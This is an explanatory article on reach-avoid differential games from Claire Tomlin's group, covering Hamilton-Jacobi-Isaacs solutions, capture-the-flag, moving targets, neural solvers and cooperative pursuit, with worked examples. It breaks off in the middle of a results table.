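# Claire Tomlin's reach-avoid games, from capture-the-flag to multiplayer pursuit

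## The two-player game and capture-the-flag

A reach-avoid game is a contest between attackers, who try to reach a target, and defenders, who try to stop them. An attacker wins if it reaches the target before a defender catches it; otherwise the defender wins, either by catching the attacker or by keeping it out forever. These are differential games, in which players steer continuously instead of taking turns. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs set out the theory in his 1960s book *Differential Games*. Control engineers use reach-avoid games to plan for the worst case. For example, a pilot who must reach a waypoint can treat nearby traffic as if it were trying to get in the way. A plan that works under that assumption also works when the traffic has no such intention.

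From about 2011, Claire Tomlin, a control engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with students and colleagues on computing which side wins a reach-avoid game and what moves it wins with. They began with capture-the-flag with one player on each side.

### The rules

*Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016) defines the two-player game that the rest of the subject builds on. One attacker and one defender move in a bounded region of the plane, which may contain obstacles. Each can move at any speed up to its own maximum, v_A for the attacker and v_D for the defender, and can change direction instantly. Each always knows where the other is. The defender captures the attacker by coming within a fixed distance of it, the capture radius R_C.

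The joint state consists of both players' positions, or four numbers for a game on a plane. If the target and obstacles don't move, the joint state determines which player can win. Chen and colleagues define two sets of joint states. The target set contains every state in which the attacker is at the target or the defender is inside an obstacle, so a defender who enters an obstacle loses. The avoid set contains every state in which the attacker is captured or inside an obstacle.

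Pure pursuit games are similar, but the evader only has to avoid capture. Zhou, Ding and colleagues point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Open-Loop Reach-Avoid Games* that a reach-avoid attacker must also consider the target, which makes the problem much harder. On an open plane, an evader as fast as its pursuer can avoid capture by running straight away. An attacker that does this loses because it never reaches the target.

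### Turning a win into a number

Who wins is a yes-or-no matter, while differential equations work on quantities. The usual bridge is to give every joint state a number whose sign carries the answer. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, do it with two functions. The function l is negative inside the target set and positive outside it. The function g is positive wherever the defender has caught the attacker or an obstacle blocks it, and negative elsewhere. Signed distances will serve for both. With a round target of radius r centred at c, and no obstacles, one can take

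l = |x_A − c| − r and g = R_C − |x_A − x_D|,

where x_A and x_D are the two positions.

Now let both players move along some pair of paths from time 0 to a deadline T. When the target and avoid sets are fixed, the outcome of that play is

outcome = min over t in [0, T] of max{ l at time t, largest value of g from 0 to t }.

The innermost term is the largest value of g so far. It can never decrease, so once the attacker is captured, it stays above zero. The maximum of this term and the current l is zero or less only if the attacker is in the target now and has avoided capture and obstacles up to now. The attacker needs just one such moment, so the formula takes the minimum over t. An outcome of zero or less therefore means that the attacker won.

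Suppose the attacker enters the target at t = 3, where l is −0.2, and the defender's closest approach so far was half a unit outside the capture radius. The record is then −0.5, so the maximum at t = 3 is −0.2 and the attacker wins. Now suppose the defender had instead got 0.1 inside the capture radius at t = 2. The maximum is positive before t = 2 because l is still positive, and it stays positive afterward because the record is at least 0.1. The attacker therefore loses, even if its path later runs through the target.

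Fisac and colleagues note that what happens after the attacker reaches the target does not affect the outcome. They also define a stricter variant in which the attacker must stay clear of the avoid set until the deadline. The size of the outcome has no simple meaning, because it mixes distance to the target with distance from capture, but it varies smoothly enough to compute. The time the attacker needs to reach the target is a more obvious score, but it jumps from a finite number to infinity at the edge of the region from which the attacker can win, and such jumps cause trouble for numerical methods.

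The attacker tries to make the outcome small and the defender tries to make it large. The value function V gives the outcome from each joint state when both play optimally. The states where V is at or below zero form the reach-avoid set, from which the attacker can guarantee a win. The defender can guarantee a win from all other states.

### Solving the equation backward

The value function V satisfies a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation. V stays constant when both players play optimally, except where reaching the target or entering the avoid set decides the game immediately. A computer solves the equation backward from the end of the game.

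The program lays a grid over the four-dimensional space of joint states. At the deadline nobody has time left to move, so V at each grid point is just the larger of l and g. The program then steps back by a short interval. At each point the attacker picks the direction that leads to the lowest value an instant later and the defender picks the one that leads to the highest. Call the value they arrive at V_next. The new entry is

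V = max{ g, min{ l, V_next } }.

The minimum counts a state as a win for the attacker if it is already at the target, and the maximum counts a state of capture as a loss, whatever would have happened afterward. Each repetition of the step lengthens the game. Once the boundary of the reach-avoid set stops moving, the result also holds for a game with no time limit. The equation for moving targets and obstacles refines this step.

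The same table supplies the strategies. The gradient of V at a joint state is a list of four slopes. Two of them, written p_A, give the change in V as the attacker's position shifts, and the other two, p_D, do the same for the defender. Over a short time V changes at the rate

v_A (a · p_A) + v_D (d · p_D),

where a and d are the players' chosen directions. The attacker lowers V fastest by heading straight against p_A at full speed, which contributes −v_A|p_A|. The defender heads along p_D and contributes +v_D|p_D|. In practice, as Zhou, Takei and colleagues, in *A General, Open-Loop Formulation for Reach-Avoid Games*, describe, a program gets the slopes by numerical differentiation on the grid. A player looks up the current joint state, finds the slopes, moves, and looks again. This is closed-loop play, in which every move answers to the current positions.

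"Whatever the defender does" needs a precise meaning when both sides move at once. If the attacker could see the defender's whole future path, the game would be too easy for it, and if it could not react at all, too hard. The theory therefore lets one side respond to the other without foresight. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) require that a player not respond differently to two opposing courses of action until the two differ. The responder may still react instantly, which gives it a slight advantage. In these games it usually doesn't matter which side has this advantage. Each player's velocity depends only on its own steering, so the two terms in the rate above separate and the order of choosing has no effect, provided the value is continuous. Open-loop methods make one side commit to its whole path before play starts, accepting a much larger disadvantage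 for that side in exchange for faster computation.

### Two errands in one game

In capture-the-flag, the attacker has to reach the flag and then bring it home, and the defender has to catch the attacker on the way in or out. Haomiao Huang, Jerry Ding, Wei Zhang and Tomlin presented their study of the game at the robotics conference ICRA in 2011, and Chen and colleagues later took the two-player HJI solution from that study. Huang, Ding and colleagues published the journal version, *Automation-Assisted Capture-the-Flag*, in 2015.

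Huang and colleagues assume only that each player has a top speed and decides rationally from the current positions. Earlier planners also assumed how the attackers would move. Chen and colleagues mention one in which the defenders expect attackers to run straight at the target, and another in which the attackers follow a fixed linear rule. A defence built on such a prediction works only while the prediction holds. The HJI solution doesn't rely on one, so its winning regions hold against any path the opponent can physically follow.

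In a NASA talk, *Hybrid Systems in Human-Centered Automation*, Tomlin (2015) showed three versions of the problem. In the flag-capture game, the attacker only has to touch the flag. In the flag-return game, the attacker starts with the flag and must reach home. The full game combines the two, and a naive solution goes wrong because an attacker can reach the flag and then have no way back.

The remedy is to solve the stages in reverse. One first computes the value function of the return game, V_return, and with it every joint state from which an attacker holding the flag gets home. Those states then become the target of the capture stage. The attacker must arrive at the flag while the defender stands somewhere that leaves the way home open, so the target function for that stage is

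l = max{ l_flag, V_return },

which is zero or less only when both conditions hold. The target is no longer a spot on the field. It is a set of joint states, and the defender's position is part of it.

In her talk, Tomlin describes the general method of chaining capture sets together backward from the final target. She applies it to a back-flip by a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors). The flip consists of an impulse, a drift and a recovery, and the engineers check that each phase's target state is one from which the next phase can succeed.

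### A worked example

In one example, an attacker and a defender move on an open plane, each with a top speed of one unit of distance per unit of time, and capture occurs on contact. The flag is at (0,0) and home is the segment from (−3,4) to (3,4). The attacker starts at (0,−1) and the defender at (1,2).

The attacker is one unit from the flag, and the defender is √5 (about 2.24) units away. The attacker reaches the flag well before the defender, so it wins the flag-capture game.

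The attacker loses the full game if the defender just waits. Whatever route the attacker takes, it picks up the flag at (0,0) while the defender is at (1,2). The points equally far from both players form the line 2x + 4y = 5. At the two ends of home, 2x + 4y equals 10 and 22, so all of home is closer to the defender.

From here the defender can mirror the attacker, matching each move with its reflection across the line. Reflection preserves lengths, so the defender never needs more speed than the attacker uses. A point on the line is its own reflection, so if the attacker steps onto the line, the defender is at the same point and catches it. If the attacker stays on its own side indefinitely, the defender wins under the rules.

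Mirroring also requires no foresight, because the defender only copies the attacker's current motion. The strategy does assume that the defender reacts instantly. If the defender lags by a time δ, it is at the reflection of the attacker's position δ earlier, and the two can be as far apart as δ times their speed when the attacker reaches the line. The defender still captures the attacker if the capture radius is at least that large.

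Geometry is enough to solve this case because the players move at constant, equal speeds on an empty field. It remains useful when the regions are simple. In *Two-Player Reconnaissance Game with Half-Planar Target and Retreat Regions* (2022), an intruder inspects one half-plane and then retreats to another while a faster defender chases it. *Pursuit Strategies for Capture-the-Flag Games With Half-Plane Flag and Return Region* (2026) covers a flag game with similar regions and several players. But if the field contains a wall, the defender's mirror image may fall inside it. The grid method needs no new ideas to handle walls and irregularly shaped targets.

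### People with smartphones

Huang and colleagues tested their solutions with human players, using a testbed named BEARCAT (Berkeley autonomy and robotics in capture-the-flag). The players carried smartphones with GPS, and quadrotors flew as scouts. A phone screen can't show a four-dimensional set, but fixing one player's position leaves a two-dimensional slice, which is a map of where the other player would be winning or losing. *CHASE* (Koditschek, 2016), the final report of a research programme that the US Air Force funded, includes an account from April 2012 of people playing in real time with such maps on their phones.

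The maps also marked regions of uncertainty. The theory assumes that each player can always see the other, but people on a real field often can't. If the defender might be in any of several places, the attacker can count a position as winning only if it wins against a defender in every one of those places. The uncertain regions showed the players where to send a quadrotor to look for an opponent or the goal.

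Other assumptions also failed in trials over varied terrain with noisy communications, which Huang (2012) describes in *Reachability-based control for human and autonomous agents in adversarial games*, a Stanford doctoral thesis supervised by Tomlin. When communications failed, or something else made the computed plan invalid, the players used the winning and losing regions to change the plan themselves. This is a good reason to show people the whole region instead of a single recommended path, which is of little use once the situation no longer matches it. Huang presents the trials as demonstrations in realistic conditions, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain over players without the maps.

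Tomlin's talk includes an apparent counterexample in which an attacker started from a losing position but won by using the reachability information to mislead the defender.

The theory permits this. In a losing position for the attacker, the defender has a winning strategy, but is guaranteed to win only by following it. A defender who does something else can let V fall below zero, and the attacker then has a winning strategy. In the worked example, one wasted unit of movement is enough. Suppose a feint draws the defender one unit to the right, to (2,2), in the time the attacker takes to run straight to the flag. The line midway between them is now x + y = 2, and the left end of home, at (−3,4), is on the attacker's side. The attacker is 5 units from it and the defender √29, about 5.39. The attacker is also nearer to every point on the straight run home, so the defender cannot cut it off.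 An attacker in a losing position therefore has good reason to feint, and a map of the winning regions shows which mistakes by the defender would be worth provoking.

### What the grid costs

Chen and colleagues solved a two-player game with obstacles using a four-dimensional grid with 45 points per dimension, or about 4.1 million points in total. The computation took roughly 30 minutes on a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory. That is too slow to do during play, but it only has to be done once for a given field, target and pair of speeds. Afterwards, a player only has to look up the current joint state.

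Doubling the number of grid points per dimension multiplies the total by 16, and a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Adding a player increases the total far more, because each player adds two dimensions and so multiplies the number of points by 45², or 2,025. Three players need about 8.3 billion points. If computing time grew only in proportion to the number of points, the half-hour job would take six weeks on a machine with much more memory.

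With four players on each side, the joint state has 16 numbers and the grid has about 3 × 10²⁶ points. The same laptop would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to finish the calculation. Faster hardware can't make up for this kind of growth, which engineers call the curse of dimensionality. For larger games, Tomlin's group gave up the exact solution and either had players commit to paths in advance or solved games between one attacker and one defender and combined the results.

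## Moving targets, moving obstacles and more dimensions

The grid solution of the two-player game assumes that the target and obstacles do not move. If the target is a moving ship, or an obstacle is a closing door, the players' positions alone no longer determine who wins, because positions that win now may lose a minute later. The value function then also depends on time, and V(x, t) is the outcome when play starts from joint state x at time t.

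Earlier methods could handle a moving target without obstacles, or a fixed target with fixed obstacles. For more general cases, researchers usually treated time as an extra coordinate of the joint state. An obstacle moving across the plane then becomes a fixed, slanted column in space and time, so the methods for fixed sets apply again. But this adds a dimension to the grid. With 45 points along the time axis, a two-player game that takes half an hour to solve would take nearly a day.

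Fisac and colleagues avoided adding time as an extra dimension. The program already steps backward through time, so at each step it can look up where the target and obstacles are at that moment. They may move, change shape, split in two or vanish, as long as these changes are known in advance for the whole game. A target that someone steers freely is another player, and its position still adds dimensions.

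### An equation with two obstacles

Write f for the velocity of the joint state, which depends on both players' moves, and V_t for the rate at which V changes with the starting time if the state stays the same. The equation is

max{ min{ V_t + H, l − V }, g − V } = 0,

with V = max{ l, g } at the deadline T. The term H is the rate at which V changes because the players move:

H = min over attacker moves, max over defender moves, of ∇V · f,

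where ∇V is the gradient of V. The functions l and g have the same meaning as in the fixed game, except that both now depend on time.

The equation follows from the principle of optimality: the best result from here equals the best result of a short opening followed by the best play from wherever the opening leads. The backward step of the fixed game, V = max{ g, min{ l, V_next } }, applies this principle to an opening of short length δ. With moving sets,

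V_next ≈ V + δ(V_t + H).

There are three cases, and the left side of the equation is zero in each. If neither l nor g determines the value, V equals V_next, so V_t + H = 0. If the attacker can do no better than the present value of l, then V = l, and V_t + H cannot be negative, since otherwise the attacker would gain by continuing to play. If g is already higher than any value the attacker can still achieve, then V = g.

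Mathematicians call l and g "obstacles" because they limit the value of V. The term doesn't refer to walls on the field, which enter the equation only through g. The function l limits V from above, because the attacker can always settle for its present distance from the target. The function g limits V from below, because a capture or a collision is final. Where the two limits conflict, g takes precedence.

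V usually has creases where it has no gradient, for instance where going left around a wall becomes as good as going right. Fisac and colleagues therefore prove that V is the equation's only viscosity solution. At a crease, this kind of solution uses the gradients of smooth functions that touch V there from above or below, and these gradients must satisfy an inequality. If one didn't, one player could do better than optimal play over a short interval, which is a contradiction.

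On the grid, each step back in time has three parts:

1. Set V to V_later + Δt · H, using the slopes of V_later, the table for the moment just after.
2. Replace V by the smaller of V and l at the current time.
3. Replace V by the larger of V and g at the current time.

Swapping the last two parts would count an attacker caught inside the target as a winner. At a crease, the slope to the left of a grid point differs from the slope to the right. The program puts the average of the two slopes into H and subtracts a correction proportional to their difference to keep the calculation stable. The only extra work compared with the fixed game is updating l and g as the sets move.

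### Grid error and the guarantee

The first test has no defender, so that Fisac and colleagues could work out the exact answer by geometry. A vehicle with a top speed of 0.5 has half a unit of time to meet a square target that moves down the plane at speed 1.5. A smaller square obstacle moves down ahead of the target at speed 1. The vehicle is too slow to chase the target, so it must intercept it. It can travel at most 0.25 units, and the target's left edge is at −0.2, so the winning region ends at −0.45 on that side.

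The vehicle cannot avoid being hit if it starts inside a triangular region below the obstacle. The obstacle is 0.2 wide and moves twice as fast as the vehicle. A vehicle directly under the obstacle's centre can escape to the side only if it starts at least 0.1 × √3, or about 0.17, below the obstacle's lower edge.

Fisac and colleagues solved this problem on six grids, from 51 to 301 points per side, and measured the error at about 20,000 points on the exact boundary. On both coarse and fine grids, the mean error was about a tenth of the grid spacing and the maximum was about half. The computed boundary therefore approaches the true one as the grid gets finer.

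The theorem guarantees a win for the exact V, but a player has only a computed approximation. On a field 20 metres wide with 51 grid points per side, an error of half a cell is 20 centimetres, so an attacker who starts 10 centimetres inside the computed winning region may actually be in a losing position. Each side can allow for this by shrinking its own winning region before relying on it, which leaves a strip between the two regions where neither side can claim a win. The right width for the strip is harder to determine, because the half-cell figure was measured in one two-dimensional problem and is not a proven bound for other games.

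States where V is exactly zero need care even without grid error. The 2015 paper counts them as wins for the attacker. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when the opponent has the advantage of reacting instantly. In its counterexample, the target is a single point. The player trying to reach it can get as close as it likes, which makes the value zero, but the opponent can always keep it from landing exactly on the point. The theorem holds if the target excludes its own edge, so that only states with V below zero count as wins. Fisac and Tomlin co-wrote the correction and do not consider the problem an immediate concern for practitioners. On a grid, the numerical error is much larger than this effect.

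### A game with a growing wall

The second test is a game in which the attacker moves freely in a square at speed 2 and the defender slides along a vertical line at speed 3. The defender intercepts the attacker by coming within 0.1 of it. The target moves up at speed 1.5, and an obstacle blocks the way to it, with gaps above and below. The obstacle's lower edge extends downward at speed 0.5, so the lower gap is closing.

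The joint state consists of three numbers, two for the attacker and one for the defender. A defender who starts near the bottom can hold the lower gap but leaves the upper gap open to attackers from a large area. A defender who starts near the top leaves the lower gap open, which helps fewer attackers because that gap is closing and the target is moving away from it.

The new method took about 3 minutes on a grid with 51 points in each of three dimensions. The older method, with time as a fourth dimension, took about 1 hour and 50 minutes with 45 points in each. The two boundaries agreed to well within a grid cell. The new method was about 37 times faster, though Fisac and colleagues describe the gain as two orders of magnitude. The older method also ran on a coarser grid. With 51 points per dimension, it would have taken about 1.9 times as long, allowing for the shorter time steps, and the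 new method would have been about 70 times faster.

### Planning in order of priority

*Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Chen, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) plans paths for groups of vehicles that each have their own destination and arrival deadline. The vehicle with the highest priority plans as if it were alone. Each later vehicle treats the paths of all those before it, widened by a safety radius, as moving obstacles. Every pair is then safe because the lower-priority vehicle has planned around the other.

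They tried it with four vehicles that move at constant speed and have a limited turning rate. Each has a position and a heading, so the joint state has 12 dimensions, far too many for a grid. Planning for the vehicles in order takes four three-dimensional calculations instead, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. The solution also gives each vehicle's latest safe departure time, the last moment at which its starting point lies in its reach-avoid set.

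Vehicles that left as late as possible didn't always arrive right at their deadlines. The fourth vehicle's deadline was 0.6, but it arrived at 0.31. The other vehicles' paths split its reach-avoid set into separate regions, and a slightly later start would have meant a long delay behind them.

The method assumes that every vehicle knows the paths of those ahead of it in the order, and that all of them keep to their plans. Cooperating vehicles have reason to share their plans and follow them. A defender does not, since it can announce a path, watch an attacker steer around it, and then go somewhere else. The calculation therefore includes no opponent, and H contains only the minimum over the vehicle's own moves.

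### Drones in three spatial dimensions

Bui, Monckton and Chen write in *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) that solving the equation on a grid is still practical only up to six or seven dimensions. A detailed model of one quadrotor has 12 state variables, so a game between two has 24. Bui and colleagues first reduce this to nine by describing the defender by its position and velocity and the attacker by its position alone. Their attacker can change velocity instantly, which no real drone can do. The result is therefore conservative for the defender, since a defender that beats such an attacker should also beat a less agile one.

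They then split the game into a six-dimensional horizontal part and a three-dimensional vertical part. The split requires separate speed limits for horizontal and vertical flight, and a cylindrical capture zone instead of a spherical one. The target and obstacles may depend only on horizontal position, so no player can fly over a building. This suits a no-fly zone better than a city with roofs of different heights.

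The defender can win both parts separately and still fail to capture the attacker. It might match the attacker's height, overshoot because of its momentum, and be too high by the time it is close enough horizontally. Bui and colleagues therefore make the defender aim for a smaller set of states, from which it can stay within capture distance whatever the attacker does. It then holds whichever part it wins first while it finishes the other. They prove that the defender wins the whole game if it wins both parts in this stricter sense and can match the attacker's height before the attacker could reach the target by its fastest route.

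In their test the defender was twice as fast as the attacker, with horizontal top speeds of 6 and 3 metres per second. Vertically, the defender could stay within 1 metre of the attacker indefinitely. Horizontally, it could not accelerate hard enough to stay within even 3 metres indefinitely, and the calculation guaranteed only 2.5 seconds within that distance. So if the defender gets close horizontally first, the proof applies only if it can match the attacker's height within those 2.5 seconds.

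The horizontal game took 3 hours to solve on a grid of about 820 million points, but the grid had only seven or eight values for each component of the defender's velocity, spaced roughly 2 metres per second apart. In a physics simulator, the defender caught an attacker that started above it and kept climbing. Bui and colleagues give no success rate over many starting conditions, and both drones' states were perfectly known.

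### Networks in place of grids

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the table of values with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. The network can be trained without precomputed solutions. The program picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Training begins at the deadline, where V is known, and works backward in time. The network uses sine functions internally because the equation involves the slopes of V, and more common designs reproduced those slopes poorly.

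Training took 16 hours for a pursuit game between two aircraft in three dimensions and 17 hours for the same game written in six. Training time depends more on how complicated V is than on the number of dimensions. In a nine-dimensional game, the network's solution included positions from which one pursuer could force two evaders to collide with each other, a danger missed by analysing each pair of aircraft separately. Bansal and Tomlin also used the equation with both obstacles to solve a ten-dimensional reach-avoid problem in 25 hours. This problem has no opponent, because the two cars cooperate to pass a stranded vehicle.

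*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) added simulated play to this training. From a random state, the program tries many sequences of moves for one player while the other chooses its moves using the slopes of the current network. The best result becomes a training example, and the program then swaps the roles. This helps in games where the network learns too slowly from the equation alone, but the quality of each example is limited by the opponent, whose moves come from a network that is still being trained.

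Teoh and colleagues study pursuit games, in which the evader has no target to reach. One of the games has six dimensions and can be solved on a grid. The evader is in danger from 7.51% of the states according to the grid solution, 7.82% according to MADR and 4.60% according to DeepReach. They also report an overlap of 0.997 between MADR and the grid solution. The overlap of the dangerous regions can be at most 7.51/7.82, or 0.96, so the reported figure must be for the safe regions, which fill most of the space.

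They then ran 100 games from states that are barely safe for the evader according to the grid solution. A pursuer using the grid solution caught DeepReach's evader in 71 games and MADR's in 17. It also caught an evader using the grid solution in 10 games, so even the grid solution's guarantee was unreliable that close to the boundary.

The largest game, between two drones, has 20 dimensions, and training took 5.4 hours. None of the pursuers tested caught MADR's evader in more than 7 of 100 one-second games. There is no exact solution to compare with at this size, and Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal guarantees to future work. They also ran the method on small real drones, including against a humanoid robot steered by a person.

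Later work has applied other networks to games closer to reach-avoid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) includes a ten-dimensional game in which two pursuers must catch an evader without hitting an obstacle or each other.

A network's errors are harder to allow for than a grid's, because they don't shrink predictably with a known spacing. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared MADR with exact solutions of the two-aircraft game and found that it overestimated the evader's safety at about half of all states. Most of these errors did not change whether a state was classed as safe or dangerous, but 2 to 3% of the dangerous states were classed as safe. Givens and colleagues changed the training to push errors toward overstating the danger, which cut that share to below 0.1%.

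Their proof that no dangerous state is labeled safe applies to the exact solution of the modified equation, which a trained network only approximates. To check a network, they test 200,000 random points and obtain an error bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the states sampled. This bound protects less against an opponent than against random disturbances, because an opponent can steer toward the remaining 1%.

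## Planning in advance and cooperative pursuit

The exact solution takes a lot of computation because both players can react at every moment, so the grid has to cover every combination of their positions. In 2012, Zhou and colleagues studied an open-loop game, in which one side commits to its whole path before play starts and the other side sees that path before choosing its own. If the attacker commits first, a computer can solve the game on a two-dimensional map of the field, however many defenders there are. Zhou and colleagues published a fuller treatment in 2017.

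### Upper and lower values

Zhou and colleagues score a game by the time J that the attacker takes to reach the target without being captured. J is infinite if the attacker never gets there. The open-loop game has two values:

upper value = min over attacker paths of (max over defender paths of J)

lower value = max over defender paths of (min over attacker paths of J)

The attacker commits first in the upper-value game, and the defender commits first in the lower-value game.

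The closed-loop value lies between the lower and upper values. An attacker that can react may still ignore the defender and follow its best committed path, so it never needs longer than the upper value. A defender that can react may also follow its best committed path, so it delays the attacker for at least the lower value. If the two bounds are equal, the closed-loop value equals them, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the committed paths are then also optimal in the closed-loop game, so neither player would gain by reacting. This does not help the attacker choose a path when both values are infinite, because every path it could take loses.

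If capture requires exact contact, the lower value is not very informative because it is just the attacker's shortest time with no defender present. The attacker knows where the defender will be at each moment and can dodge a single point with an arbitrarily small detour.

The capture-the-flag example shows how far the lower value can be from the closed-loop value. The attacker has the flag at (0,0), the defender is at (1,2), and home lies along the line y = 4. The lower value is 4, the length of a straight run home. But the defender can keep the attacker out forever by mirroring its moves, so the closed-loop and upper values are both infinite. If a feint has drawn the defender to (2,2), the attacker can safely reach only the part of home to the left of (−2,4). The lower value is still 4, but the upper value is now √20, or about 4.47. The closed-loop value is also √20, because the defender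 can still hold the line midway between them by mirroring the attacker.

With a positive capture radius, the defender blocks an area instead of a point, and the lower value becomes more useful. This value is hard to compute exactly because the defender must consider every response the attacker could make to its entire path. Zhou and colleagues compute a simpler bound in which the defender runs to one spot and stays there as an obstacle. The defender must get there before the attacker can pass or finish the game. For each such spot, the program finds the attacker's shortest way around, and the defender picks the spot that causes the longest delay.

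### The safe-reachable set

Suppose the attacker commits to a path and announces it. The path is safe exactly when the attacker can reach every point on it, including the last, before the defender can. Otherwise, the defender can go to a point it reaches no later than the attacker and wait there.

The safe-reachable set contains every point the attacker can reach by such paths. If the set touches the target, the attacker can commit to a plan that is sure to win. Otherwise, the defender can defeat any plan the attacker announces. The upper value is the attacker's shortest time to the target along a path inside the set.

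Comparing straight-line arrival times is not enough to find the set. Suppose the attacker starts at (0,0) with speed 2 and the defender at (3,0) with speed 1, on an open field with capture on contact. The defender can reach every point in a circle of radius 2 around (4,0) at least as early as the attacker. The point (6.5,0) lies outside the circle, and the attacker could run straight there in 3.25 seconds, against the defender's 3.5. But the straight path passes through the circle, and the shortest path around it takes 3.9 seconds, longer than the defender needs. The point is not safe-reachable, so a faster attacker can't count on reaching the region just behind a slower defender.

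The definition is circular because the set depends on the attacker's arrival times, and the arrival times depend on which paths stay inside the set. Zhou and colleagues compute both together by modifying the fast marching method, which computes arrival times outward from a starting point.

The arrival time w rises more steeply where movement is slow. On a grid with spacing h, the update for a point where the attacker's top speed is f solves

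(w − w_x)² + (w − w_y)² = (h/f)²,

where w_x is the earlier of the arrival times at the left and right neighbours and w_y is the earlier of those above and below. If only one neighbour can supply an earlier time, the program uses that one alone. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Spread arrival times from each defender, and record the earliest time at which any defender could capture an attacker at each point.
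2. Set the attacker's starting point to zero and compute provisional times for its neighbours.
3. Take the point with the smallest provisional time. If the attacker gets there before any defender could capture it, accept the time and update the neighbours. Otherwise, mark the point as unreachable.
4. Repeat until no reachable points are left.

One pass is enough because times only increase along a path. When the program takes the point with the smallest provisional time, it has already settled every earlier point on the way there. Later paths have to go around unreachable points. To recover the attacker's path, the program begins at the target point with the earliest time and follows the steepest decrease in w back to the start.

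For a grid with M points, the computation grows as M log M. A second defender only adds another set of arrival times in step 1.

### Simulated games

Zhou and colleagues tested a field where obstacles with an opening between them separated the attacker from the target. The defender had a quarter of the attacker's speed. In the lower-value calculation, the defender moved to block the opening, which forced the attacker to go up and around the obstacles. The upper-value calculation produced matching paths, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that these paths are also optimal when both players can react. The lower-value calculation took 1.25 seconds on a laptop, using a grid of 100 by 100 points.

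The 2017 version used a map of the Berkeley campus with 400 by 400 points. Players moved at full speed on walkways, more slowly through vegetation and not at all through buildings. In one game, two attackers faced two defenders. One attacker was three times as fast as the defenders and the other twice as fast, and the program found each attacker a path that was safe from both defenders. In another, one slow defender chose a position that delayed two attackers. Each calculation took less than half a second on a desktop computer. An exact solution for four players would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ grid points, even with 45 points per dimension.

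### What a committed plan misses

An analysis that assumes the attacker plans in advance may wrongly rule out a win for an attacker that will react to the defender. For example, suppose the target is two doors 20 metres apart in a long wall. The defender starts midway between the doors and moves along the inside of the wall at 1 metre per second. The attacker starts outside, opposite the defender and 30 metres from the wall, with a top speed of 2 metres per second.

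The attacker is 31.6 metres from each door and needs 15.8 seconds to reach either one. The defender can reach either door in 10 seconds, so it defeats any announced plan, and the upper value is infinite. But an attacker that reacts can run to the wall midway between the doors and then go to whichever door is farther from the defender. The defender is at least 10 metres from that door and needs at least 10 seconds to reach it, while the attacker needs only 5, so the attacker wins.

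A partial remedy is to recompute the plan during play. The attacker follows its path for a short time, notes the defender's new position and solves the problem again. The rest of the old path is still safe, so the new plan is never worse, and it may be shorter if the defender has moved suboptimally. Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't require predicting the defender's behaviour. However, the attacker must be able to see the defender during play, whereas the original plan works even if the attacker never learns the defender's position again.

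If there is no plan at the start, recomputing may not produce one. In the example with the doors, the first calculation finds no path for the attacker. If it ran towards the wall anyway, a winning plan would appear after 6.3 seconds, when it was 17.3 metres away, but the calculation gives it no reason to do so. Zhou and colleagues suggest falling back on slower methods when the open-loop calculation finds no plan.

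### Shrinking the evader's territory

Pursuers can use the safe-reachable set as a guide by recomputing it at every moment. In *Guaranteed Decentralized Pursuit-Evasion in the Plane with Multiple Pursuers* (2011), Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied a game of pure pursuit, with several pursuers chasing one evader. Each pursuer moved to shrink the area the evader could safely reach. They considered players of equal speed in convex regions, where the straight line between any two points stays inside. In *Safe-Reachable Area Cooperative Pursuit* (2012), Huang, Zhou and colleagues extended the method to regions of other shapes and to faster pursuers.

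When all players move at the same speed in a convex region and capture happens on contact, the safe-reachable set is the evader's Voronoi cell, the set of points nearer to the evader than to any pursuer. Huang and colleagues also use this cell when the capture radius is positive. The rate of change of the cell's area is a sum with one term for each player's motion, so each pursuer can minimise its own term without negotiating with the others. They still cooperate, because every pursuer's position affects the shape of the cell.

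The best direction follows from a short calculation. Let D be the distance from a pursuer to the evader and L the length of the border between them. The border lies on the line midway between the two players, so its midpoint is D/2 ahead of the pursuer and some distance m to the side.

- If the pursuer moves a small distance ε towards the evader, the border moves ε/2 the same way, and the cell loses an area of Lε/2.
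- If it moves ε sideways, towards the side where the midpoint lies, the border tilts by an angle of about ε/D. The cell loses area on one side and gains some on the other, for a net loss of Lmε/D.

The area shrinks fastest if the pursuer divides its motion between the two directions in the ratio L/2 to Lm/D, or equivalently D/2 to m, which takes it straight towards the midpoint of the border. If the evader is 6 metres away and the midpoint is 4 metres to the side, heading for the midpoint shrinks the cell 5/3 times as fast as running straight at the evader. A pursuer that shares no border with the cell runs straight at the evader.

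Huang and colleagues prove that if the region is bounded and convex, all players have the same top speed and the capture radius is positive, this rule captures the evader in finite time, whatever the evader does. With a single pursuer, the area of the evader's cell never grows. The evader can keep the area constant only by running at full speed toward the midpoint the pursuer is heading for, which brings the two closer together. The proof combines the area and the squared distance between the players into one quantity that must keep falling. It covers a single pursuer in detail, then applies the same argument to any pursuer that borders the cell to extend the result to several.

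For a 10-by-10 square, a top speed of 1 and a capture radius of 0.5, the constants in the theorem's proof give a time limit for capture of more than a billion units. In a simulation with these settings, one pursuer took 8.31 units to catch an evader steered by a person.

Huang and colleagues also compared the area-shrinking rule with running straight at the evader, using 500 random starting positions for each combination of region and number of pursuers. The simulated evader repeatedly headed for the farthest point it could safely reach. The table gives the share of trials in which shrinking the area led to a faster capture.

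| Number of pursuers | Convex region | Simple non-convex region | Complex non-convex region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 91.6% | 67.2% | 48.2% |
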